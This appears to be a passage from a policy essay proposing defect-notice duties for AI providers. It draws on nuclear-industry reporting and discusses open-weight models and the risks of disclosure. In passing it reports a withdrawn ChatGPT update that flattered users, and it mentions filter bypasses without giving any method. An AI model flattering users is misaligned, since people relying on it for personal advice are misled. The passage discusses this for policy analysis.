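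*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that once a provider has published a model's weights, it cannot fix the copies other people are running. Defect notices are most useful for these models because only the people running them can make the fix, but the provider may not know who they are. The EU exempts many open-source models from the duty to document limitations for downstream companies, unless the models pose systemic risk.

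Public notices could also help attackers. *To Err is AI* warns that disclosure gives them a guide to unpatched flaws, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would be a target. Neither of the 2025 accounts posed much risk, because nobody could exploit a flattering update that OpenAI had withdrawn or a routing error that Anthropic had repaired. Publishing a method of bypassing a filter would be riskier, so the provider could give the method to the regulator and tell customers only that the filter was weaker, since when, and what extra checks to use.

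Part 21's approach of letting purchasers judge the hazard would suit model providers, who seldom know how customers use their models. If Anthropic had promptly sent its customers a notice about the routing bug, an advertising agency could have ignored it and a company that writes pharmacy labels could have rechecked its work. Anthropic would have needed to know only how to contact them.

If a misuse filter is faulty, the provider itself has to evaluate the fault and report it to a regulator. Customers cannot judge the danger to the public, and some of them may be the people the filter is meant to stop.

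Relying on customers to evaluate defect notices also fails when the customers are consumers. Nuclear purchasers employ engineers who can evaluate a notice, but someone who asks ChatGPT for personal advice can't evaluate one about sycophancy. A provider that runs its own consumer product is in the position of both the supplier and the plant operator, so it should find out how people use the product. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.
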